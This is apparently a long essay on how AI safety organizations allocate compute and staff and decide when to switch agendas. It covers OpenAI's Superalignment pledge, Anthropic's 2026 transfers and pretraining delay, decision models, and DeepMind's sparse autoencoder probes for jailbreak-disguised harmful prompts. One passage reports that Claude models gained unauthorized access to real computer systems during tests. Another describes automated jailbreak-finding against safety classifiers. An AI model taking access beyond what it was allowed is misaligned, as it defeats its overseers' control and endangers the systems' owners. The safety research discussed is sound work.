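| Recorded forecasts | MIRI compared its 2016 forecasts with what happened | Staff and leaders all give probabilities, and someone scores them |

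Separate leads are useful because they can act on their disagreements. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, starts from a puzzling behaviour and tries many methods until it understands what is happening. That is quite different from trying to explain a model piece by piece, and Anthropic could support both. But a lead who has to ask the founder for every new post is not very independent. If five leads had their own budgets, they could approve unusual ideas separately, which is what raised the chance of approval from 6% to 67% in the earlier example.

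Exploratory time lets researchers try such ideas with fewer resources. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers often aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They recommend checking in with someone outside the project when the time is up, and extending the project no more than once if it still has no results on a concrete task. This limit suits small ideas much better than long bets like Olah's, which would have failed almost any such test in its early years. The team's members said in their announcement that they disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

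Written dissent is easy to introduce, but leaders can ignore it. The footnote in MIRI's announcement that argued for continuing with research did not change the strategy. Still, readers can use it to judge later who was right, and new staff can see from it that someone respected inside the organization disagreed. Written dissent would have more effect if leaders had to publish a response.

Outside reviewers are hard to choose. The people who know an agenda best are often its leader's former collaborators, and in the life sciences such collaborators may have helped to keep newcomers out. A better panel might include one former collaborator, someone from a competing agenda, and someone who would have to use the results. ARC's willingness to publicize criticism is admirable, but a critic who reads only published work will learn late that a project is failing.

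Another option is to have one person start an agenda and a different person decide whether to continue it. Staw and Jerry Ross gave this advice, at first based mainly on studies of students. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organization and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). None of the safety organizations in the table has described such a rule. A company could adopt one fairly easily, but at a twelve-person institute the founder may be the only person who understands the work well enough to judge it. In that case, a board member with a technical adviser might be the best available substitute.

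Recorded forecasts are probably the best place for a small institute to start, because they take a few hours and don't reduce the leader's authority. They work only if the questions are specific. In 2023, Anthropic's staff could have estimated the chances of two things happening by the end of 2025: that interpretability would reveal a serious problem in a frontier model after ordinary tests had missed it, and that anyone would fully explain such a model. The answer to the first would have been yes, because of the work on Sonnet 4.5, and the answer to the second would have been no. Someone confident about both would have had a reason to keep the interpretability team but change its goal.

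## Who controls the people and compute that safety teams depend on?

A research lead with a protected budget has some independence from the director, but both depend on whoever pays for the work. At an AI company, that is an executive who also has to fund products and the next model. In Gan's model of a laboratory, extra compute for safety has to be taken from customers or capability research. Much the same is true of experienced engineers. Executives can therefore change what a safety team works on by changing how much compute and how many engineers it gets, without discussing its agendas.

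### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then using "vast amounts of compute" to multiply its efforts. To train such a system, the team first needed progress on scalable oversight. To check the result, it would search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internals, and test those checks on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The team therefore had a few research agendas of its own, and most of that work presumably needed large models and many processors.

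OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team lasted less than eleven months, and about six people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It drew its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers with a new project could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

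Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. But Leike gave a similar account publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true. A team with a guaranteed share of compute shouldn't need an influential co-founder to get it, so in either case the pledge gave little protection.

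The shortage also affected what the team studied. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. A compute shortage can stop work that nobody has rejected on its merits. The agendas that survive are the ones that need the least compute, whether or not they are the most important.

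OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach to safety with much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Shah and Farquhar later made a good case for working on current models, so this was a defensible view. It may have been one reason OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute. If so, OpenAI would have done better to tell the team that its agenda had lost support than to leave it applying for compute every quarter.

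### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the rest in the fourth. The team's first-year share could therefore have been anywhere from 1% to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Kahn's reporting shows that OpenAI didn't keep the promise on the first reading. It doesn't show whether the team got less than five units, so on the third reading OpenAI might technically have been on schedule when it closed the team. The third reading also fits the original plan, in which most of the compute would be useful only after someone had built an automated researcher. But a promise like this is easy to abandon in the first year if most of the compute isn't due until the fourth.

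The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", and OpenAI would go on acquiring more. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, safety's share would have shrunk quickly. For example, if OpenAI's supply started at 100 units and doubled every year, a constant 20 units for safety would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI also made the pledge to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to a particular team, and it expected "many teams to contribute". It could therefore have counted other teams' work towards the 20%, although Kahn doesn't report that it did.

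In OpenAI's defence, 25 people might not have been able to use so much compute well. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. A fifth of that would be $1 billion, or $40 million for each member of the team. The pledge covered a different and probably smaller stock of compute, but the amount would still have been very large, and OpenAI's customers and other researchers could have used those processors immediately. OpenAI could have published a schedule that started low and rose as the team grew, and let the team carry over what it didn't use. Instead, the promise was too vague for the team to enforce.

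### Reorganizations at OpenAI in 2026

Executives can also reassign a safety team's staff. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became the company's chief futurist. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) benefits everyone, so its closure was a smaller loss to alignment research than its name suggests.

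The Preparedness team did more technical work, assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

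Both accounts are consistent with senior people in different parts of the company each taking responsibility for one kind of risk. They differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

TNW makes a fair case for such an arrangement. People in a central risk team may write warnings that nobody acts on, whereas a biologist who sits with the engineers building a system can influence it directly. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together or clearly owns the decision to stop a model. Somebody at OpenAI could still make that decision in early August, when the company slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold it considered critical. But this happened within days of the change, so it isn't much of a test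 of the new structure.

The spokesperson did not say who controls the resources. If Jain can decide how many people work on each risk, OpenAI still has one person who can rebalance its safety work. If the managers of the surrounding teams decide, a specialist in biological risk has to compete for engineers with those managers' other work, and Jain may learn of a shortage only when an assessment is late.

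### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic moved people towards safety and security in 2026. In April, it began shifting about 150 product engineers to security, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic announced this in August, along with other changes, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the engineers as seconded, which would mean they could later return to their products.

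A second group came from the teams that make Claude more capable. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that over 100 more technical employees were moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists their old areas as reinforcement learning, pretraining (the long first stage of training) and inference (running the finished model). Dozens of their colleagues had already made the same move indefinitely in recent months. Those now moving included several of the most senior leaders of capabilities teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

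These are the people safety teams find hard to hire, since someone who has trained Claude knows the company's systems better than any outside applicant. Still, the figures are too high as a measure of growth in safety research, because much of the work is security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Security is important, but a model that nobody can steal may still deceive its owner. Engineers from inference will also help some agendas more than others. They could probably help build a monitor within weeks, but they would be of little use to a theorist.

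Anthropic also slowed the competing work by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

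Some readers doubted that this was much of a sacrifice. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the time and processors for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would expose this. A third pointed to the staff transfers as further evidence that the sacrifice was real. That seems right, because a company can present a gap in its training schedule as a pause more easily than it can spare the people who lead its capabilities teams.

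A deeper objection is that the help may come too late. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes that strategy as racing to the most capable AI Anthropic thinks it can control, then using its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay would use up all of it unless rivals slowed down too. They may be doing so. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. But an organization can't count on that when it plans its research, and six weeks is a short time for a new arrival to learn an agenda and contribute to it.

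### Shares, budgets and transfers

The two companies used three different ways of supplying safety teams, each with its own weakness.

| Arrangement | Example | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Long projects that may have little to show for years | Nobody defines the share, or nobody can enforce it |
| Reviewed budget | OpenAI's quarterly compute budget | The company's freedom to move resources where they seem most useful | Work with a launch date keeps winning over research with uncertain results |
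| Emergency transfer | Anthropic's moves in 2026 | The ability to respond quickly to a growing danger | People arrive late and untrained, or leave when the pressure eases |

A company could combine these approaches. For example, it could guarantee safety teams 10% of all research compute each quarter, let them compete for more at each review, and keep a list of engineers it could transfer in an emergency. The guarantee would cover projects that need several years, and the reviews would keep the company from reserving processors that nobody was using. Engineers on the list could spend a few weeks a year with a safety team so that they already knew some of the work when an emergency came.

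Enforcement is harder, because a company can break a promise to its own staff. Outsiders could help. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent but have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require them. They are meant to check safety practices and risk controls, but they could also find out how much compute a safety team received and how many of its requests managers refused. Publishing such figures every year would have made the dispute over Superalignment fairly easy to settle.

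A company can also promise a result and leave its managers to find the people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* publishes some of the company's highest-priority safety goals, partly because many of them need several departments to work together. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models could be, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) discusses this proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

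Such a rule would change the incentives inside a company. In 2023, an executive who refused Superalignment's request had more compute left for everything else. Under Pachocki's proposal, denying the safety team resources could delay the executive's own next model. The proposal's weak point is measurement, because one suggested measure, pretraining loss, only reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable without approaching the limit. Safety researchers would also be under pressure to work on whatever counted towards the milestone, and an agenda like ARC's, which prepares for existing methods to fail, might not count at all.

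Limits of this kind address a problem that no budget share can solve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that investing in risk prevention was not enough unless companies also slowed the growth of capabilities. A safety team with a steady fifth of the compute can still fall behind if the other four fifths become much more productive. There is some evidence that this is happening. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought much of the gain came from AI's help.

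### When compute does the work of researchers

In its 2023 plan, OpenAI assumed that compute would eventually replace most of the people on an alignment team. This has partly happened, for example in Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents.

Red-teaming at Anthropic is a second example. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat the bounty's hundreds of participants combined, with only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on October 6 with an automated system. It compared the system with bounties run between April and September against its biological weapons classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic was judging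 its own system, and someone had to decide which set of findings was more substantial. But finding jailbreaks was well suited to automation, because it is usually possible to see whether a request got past a filter.

Most safety research is harder to check, which limits how far compute can replace people. In a hypothetical team of ten, each researcher completes one experiment a week, spending 30 hours running it and 10 hours judging the results. If agents run the experiments, each researcher has 40 hours for judging and can handle four experiments, so the team's output rises from ten a week to 40. Doubling the number of agents after that only adds results that no one has time to judge. If an agent's work takes 20 hours to judge because no person watched it being done, the team can handle only 20 experiments a week.

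The 40 experiments would need 1,200 hours of agents' time. At Chen and colleagues' rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, that costs $4,800 a week, compared with $60,000 for the ten people. But the experiments also need processors, and running four times as many takes roughly four times as much compute. The team gets far more done for each salary but depends more on the people who control the company's compute. If they refused its requests, as happened to Superalignment, the team would now lose research labour as well as equipment.

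The people who control compute will also have more reason to refuse safety teams' requests. If agents speed up capability research, as METR's review suggests, every processor lent to a safety team could have been used to improve the next model. Regular reviews may further disadvantage agendas whose progress is hard to measure. A team using automated red-teaming can present hundreds of working jailbreaks at a quarterly meeting, while a team studying debate may have a few results that take an hour to explain.

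The best argument for moving leaders of capabilities teams to safety may be that safety teams need people who can judge all this work. Someone who has run large training projects can quickly tell whether an agent's experiment was sound. They may be much worse at telling whether the experiment provides any evidence about a future model that is trying to deceive its evaluators, and they need to work with someone who has thought about that for years.

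Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can go ahead during that time, so in effect safety teams will have the company's best automated researcher to themselves for two weeks. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the waits would cover about 15% of the time. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which at the same pace would cover most or all of the gap between models.

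The head start is useful only if the safety teams also get enough compute to run the model and enough people to check its work. Checking will be hardest in those two weeks because the evaluators will have had little time to learn how the new model behaves.

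## When should an organization move people from one agenda to another?

An organization may move people because it thinks an area needs more work, as Anthropic did in 2026 with alignment and security. More often, it considers a move because an agenda has produced disappointing results or another now looks better. Simple calculations can help show how much a bad result should lower the leaders' confidence, which agenda to try first, and how long a move takes to make up for the work it disrupts. The inputs are guesses, and those used here are invented, but colleagues can debate a number more easily than a general feeling that things are going badly.

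### How much one bad result should count

Suppose an institute's leaders think an agenda has a 30% chance of transforming its area. They run an experiment that has a 50% chance of failing if the agenda is transformative and a 90% chance if it is not. The experiment fails. Beforehand, the chance that the agenda was transformative and the experiment would fail was 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The chance that the agenda was not transformative and the experiment would fail was 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The probability that the agenda is transformative is now 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or about 19%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

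A second failure lowers the figure to 12%, a third to 7% and a fourth to 4%, provided the experiments are independent. A success would have changed the estimate much more, from the original 30% to 68%, because success is five times as likely if the agenda is transformative (0.5 against 0.1). It would take about three failures to undo that increase. One failure is therefore a poor reason to move a team when most experiments fail anyway.

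The result depends on how hard the test was. If a transformative agenda would fail it with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, four failures leave a 14% chance that the agenda is transformative, not 4%. Two leaders can therefore agree about the starting probability and the results and still disagree about stopping. They should write down these probabilities before the experiment, because a leader who chose the agenda may later decide that the test was unfair. Staw's experiment suggests this bias, but later studies only partly support it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers choosing a test ask whether success would really convince them that they had made progress towards their larger goal.

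Failures count for less when the experiments are related. Suppose all four experiments use the same small model, and there is a 40% chance that the model is so unsuitable that every experiment on it will fail. Each experiment's overall chance of failure is still 0.5 for a transformative agenda and 0.9 for an ordinary one. Four failures now leave the agenda with a 20% chance of being transformative, about the same as after one failure. The later failures are mostly evidence that the model is unsuitable, the chance of which rises from 40% to 66%. A fifth experiment would be much more informative on a different model than on the same one.

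Leaders can also choose the order of their tests. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) advises researchers to start with the task that gives the most information per unit of time, rather than the easiest one. A one-week test with a 30% chance of ruling out an agenda should usually come before a two-month test with a 50% chance, because if the agenda fails the first test, the organization can skip the second.

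### Which agenda to try first

An agenda can be worth continuing even when its chance of success is low. ARC's director gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance and still thinks the work is worthwhile. The decision to move people also depends on how valuable success would be, what an attempt would require and what else the staff could do.

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a simple version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, pays to open each one, and keeps only the best reward found. If a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its score is z = R − c/p. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest score first, and to stop once the best reward found is larger than the score of every box still closed.

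| Agenda | Cost (c) | Chance of success (p) | Reward (R) | Expected net value alone (pR − c) | Score (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 75 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 50 |

The score is the reward the organization would already need to have for another attempt to break even on average. A's score is 75 because an organization that already has 75 would have a 0.2 chance of gaining another 25 by trying A. That chance is worth 5, which is what A costs.

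The organization should start with agenda A, even though B looks better on its own. If A succeeds, its reward of 100 exceeds B's score of 50, so the organization stops. If A fails, it tries B, which is worth 30. The expected total is −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 39. If the organization starts with B, it will try A even if B succeeds, because B's reward of 60 is below A's score of 75. It therefore always tries both, and the expected total is 37.8. Both orders lead to the same best result, but starting with A saves B's cost of 6 the one time in five that A succeeds, which explains the difference of 1.2.

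That gain is small, as is the one in Weitzman's own example, which compares two ways of developing a cheaper production process. The first costs less, takes half as long and is worth 55.5 on its own, while the second is worth 19.7. Starting with the second, which looks worse, still gives a slightly higher expected value than starting with the first (56.3 against 55.9). *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case in terms of what the searcher learns. The result of opening the long shot first can change what the searcher does next, whereas a searcher who opens the safer box first will try the long shot next whatever happens.

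A deadline can reverse the order. If the organization has time for only one attempt, it should choose B, which is worth 30, over A, which is worth 15. An institute that expects dangerous AI within two years and needs eighteen months for each agenda has time for only one, so it has less reason to begin with one that is unlikely to succeed.

The scores can also change as results arrive. With costs and rewards unchanged, A stays ahead of B as long as its chance of success is above 10%. If pilot experiments on A fail with the same probabilities as before, 0.5 and 0.9, one failure lowers its chance from 20% to 12%, and A still goes first. A second failure lowers it to 7%, and B moves ahead. Weitzman's original model doesn't allow for such pilots, or for abandoning a project halfway. But *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule of this kind is still optimal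 for many forms of learning during the search.

Weitzman also assumed that the boxes' rewards are independent. If they are related, he thought it plausibly better to open a box that reveals something about the others, though he found no simple rule for this. For a safety organization, that might mean first trying an agenda that tests an assumption several other agendas share.

### Learning while the work goes on

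A year spent on an agenda usually produces some useful results and a better idea of what another year would bring. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. With each play, the gambler earns something and learns more about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may never return to a better one that started badly.

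Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, treat Weitzman's problem as the simplest example of a more general method, which compares each uncertain option with a certain reward that would be equally attractive. The method also solves many bandit problems, but only under strict conditions. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) lists an unlimited time horizon, a constant discount rate, and work on only one option at a time, and cites a proof that the method does not extend to bandits with switching costs. Safety organizations face deadlines, run several agendas at once and lose output when they move people, so they can't use the exact solution.

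A rougher rule, the upper confidence bound, ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their value. If a familiar agenda is expected to yield between 4 and 6 units and a new one between 1 and 7, the rule ranks the new one first, even though its average is lower. The range narrows as results come in, so the new agenda stays first only if it performs well.

*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) found that a modified version of this rule closely matched how four large American laboratories chose which protein structures to study. Across the full set of laboratories, 98% of trials failed, 71% of projects received only one trial, and fewer than 4% received more than ten. In simulations where the four laboratories didn't explore, they produced 51% fewer published structures.

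A safety organization should not expect a benefit of that size. The laboratories each ran about 35 trials a day, and a published structure was a clear success, whereas an agenda such as debate may take months to produce one result that people can interpret. The finding still supports making many small attempts and following up only a few, if an organization can find attempts that take little enough staff time and compute.

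### How long a move takes to pay off

Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of work a month on the current agenda and would produce 1.3 on a new one, but would produce nothing for the first three months after moving. Over the T months that remain, staying produces T units and moving produces 1.3 × (T − 3), so moving produces more only if T is greater than 13. With 12 months left, moving would produce 11.7 units instead of 12, and with 24 months left, it would produce 27.3 instead of 24.

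| Monthly output after moving | One month lost | Three months lost | Six months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 1.3 | About 4 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2.0 | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The table gives the time that must remain for a move to break even, compared with staying at 1.0. A move is worthwhile only if the researcher's work will stay useful for longer than that. A grant may end sooner, or AI may make the work obsolete, as Christiano expects to happen eventually at ARC. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that switching costs become negligible in bandit problems with an unlimited horizon, but an institute with eighteen months of funding can't ignore them. Frequent moves can lose more than they gain. Someone who moved every year to an agenda worth 1.3, losing three months each time,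 would produce less than a colleague who stayed at 1.0.

It can help to estimate separately how long a researcher needs to wrap up work on one agenda and how long they need to get started on another. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) makes a similar distinction for switching between options in general. A researcher might need one month to finish a paper and document code, and two to learn the new area. The organization can shorten the first period by moving people when a project ends, and the second by choosing a nearby agenda. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers report that their skills and tools carried over well to problems outside traditional interpretability, which suggests their move was relatively easy.

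Studies of scientists who move far from their earlier work have mixed results. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that research has less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work. This held across fields and career stages. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving, and that changing journal preferences might explain part of the result. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who changed direction more tended to have a larger rise in citations. People who choose to move may have an unusually good reason, so moves that a director orders may not produce the same rise.

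Part of the penalty may come from other people's doubts about newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing fields were at a disadvantage as early as doctoral admissions. It also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone in the new field removed about three quarters of that disadvantage. In an organization, a respected member of the new team could vouch for the people joining it. But none of these studies measures months of lost output, so an organization will probably get its best estimate from its own previous moves.

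### A weak idea or weak execution

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, changed direction twice between 2021 and 2023. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt speak frankly about what went wrong.

Redwood's first agenda was adversarial training, making a system more reliable by training it on attempts to fool it. Its researchers tried to build a classifier that would stop a language model from ever adding an injury when it continued a fan fiction story. The whole technical staff, about six people at first, worked on this for six months, and then the team shrank to four. In late 2021, Redwood's leaders thought the project had gone well and opened a second agenda, interpretability. Shlegeris now considers that judgement premature and thinks the project went surprisingly badly. Redwood had chosen too large a project for a first attempt, and Shlegeris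 wishes it had begun with a one-month project, so that mistakes would have wasted less time.

The interpretability work had a clearer test, because by late 2022 Redwood could score explanations of what was happening inside a model. It scored several that researchers had proposed over the years, and the results were poor enough to shake the team's confidence. Redwood then looked for problems where using a model's internals should work better than simpler methods.

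Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to poor research judgement, including about when to give up. Yet both think that Redwood probably should not have worked on interpretability at all. Inexperience, like the unsuitable model in the earlier example, can make every experiment fail even when the agenda is good. Leaders can check for this by asking the team to reproduce a result that others have already confirmed. If it can't, its failures are weak evidence against the agenda, and the leaders should fix the team's methods or bring in someone more experienced before they abandon the idea.

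### Benefits and morale

The switching calculation counts only the output that someone has decided to measure. If the old agenda also trains junior researchers and produces tools for other teams, and these benefits are worth another 0.2 units a month, it produces 1.2 units a month against the new agenda's 1.3, and the break-even time rises from 13 months to 39. The new agenda may have uncounted benefits too.

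Measures can also become misleading. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports Google DeepMind's use of practical test tasks but objects that Google DeepMind never explains how researchers would notice when a task had stopped reflecting the real goal. An organization could then keep moving people to work that improves scores but not safety. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries more broadly that a new generation of researchers will give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they know what they are giving up. Greenblatt similarly wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now attempts too little ambitious research.

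Some staff may leave instead of moving, as happened at MIRI. If two people in a team of ten resign and nobody replaces them, the other eight would produce 10.4 units a month on the new agenda, compared with 10 from the original team, and the move would take 78 months to break even. Staying on the old agenda can also damage morale, particularly if the researchers no longer believe in it. A director should ask the researchers before choosing the numbers, since they may know how likely they are to leave and how badly the work is going.

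### Leaving a few people behind

In Weitzman's model, the searcher can return to an earlier reward at any time, but a research organization can't rely on being able to return to an earlier agenda, because old code stops working with new models and the people who understood it find other jobs. *A more general Pandora's rule?* describes a version of the problem in which the searcher must take each reward immediately or lose it, and says that this version is unlikely to have a simple answer.

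Keeping a small group on the old agenda preserves a chance to return. Suppose ten people could move and 24 months remain. With the earlier figures, each person who moves adds 3.3 units, so leaving two behind gives up 6.6 units out of a possible 273. If the agenda later becomes promising again and those two let a team of ten restart six months sooner, they save about 60 units. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of a revival is above 11%.

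An agenda's chance of recovering should depend on why it disappointed. A new model might revive an agenda that failed because current models were too weak, but there is little reason to keep anyone on one whose central idea has been proved wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and do not claim that it is useless or should stop.

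Two people may be too few to make much progress, and a small group can easily survive for years because nobody wants to close it. Its job should therefore be limited to tasks such as maintaining the tools, following other organizations' work and repeating the most informative experiment whenever a much stronger model appears. The leaders should decide in advance what result would bring the others back, and when to close the group if that result doesn't come. If the group's work takes only a day or two a week, the two researchers can spend the rest of their time on the new agenda with their former colleagues.

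## What did Google DeepMind do when sparse autoencoders disappointed?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was setting aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken up much of its previous year. At the time, the team published its reasoning and the experiment behind the decision, and in December it described what it thought it had done wrong. Few safety teams have documented a change of agenda so fully. Other researchers had much the same evidence, and some, notably at Anthropic, kept using SAEs.

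### How the two tools work

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word the model reads. The individual numbers rarely mean much. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. It represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and adds together the few patterns that apply at that moment.

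An SAE tries to undo the addition. Its encoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, d, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers each, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time. Training pushes an SAE to reconstruct each activation accurately while using few features. The standard version minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts the features will represent, so they interpret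 each feature after training by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to read them and suggest a label.

With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the concept first. To detect harmful intent, they collect prompts with and without it, record the model's activations, and fit one weight for each activation. The weighted sum, w·x + b, should be high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. A probe needs labelled examples, but training and running it takes very little compute.

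### Why SAEs attracted so much effort

In autumn 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of researchers reported that SAEs could find understandable features in small language models, including features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Google DeepMind's team produced at least two of them, as well as Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

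SAEs appealed to researchers because they might translate any activation into readable features, which would make many other interpretability problems far easier. Progress also seemed easy to measure, because researchers could plot how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations against how many features it used, and each new design improved the curve. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check directly whether an SAE had found the right ones.

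### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on the team looked for a test that didn't require such a list. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with problems like detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that simpler tools didn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when disguised with a jailbreak, because people outside interpretability also care about it.

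The researchers expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar data. A dense probe, which can use every number in the activation, may pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to one or a few SAE features is less able to do this. If harmful intent was a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, those concepts should still be present when the wording changed.

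The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It trained the probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. It then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, meaning prompts from different sources with different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat an alarming request in capital letters rather than carry it out.

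The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | On familiar data | On out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | Above 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Below the dense probe |
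| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's copy of the activation | Almost unchanged | Lower by about 0.04 to 0.05 |

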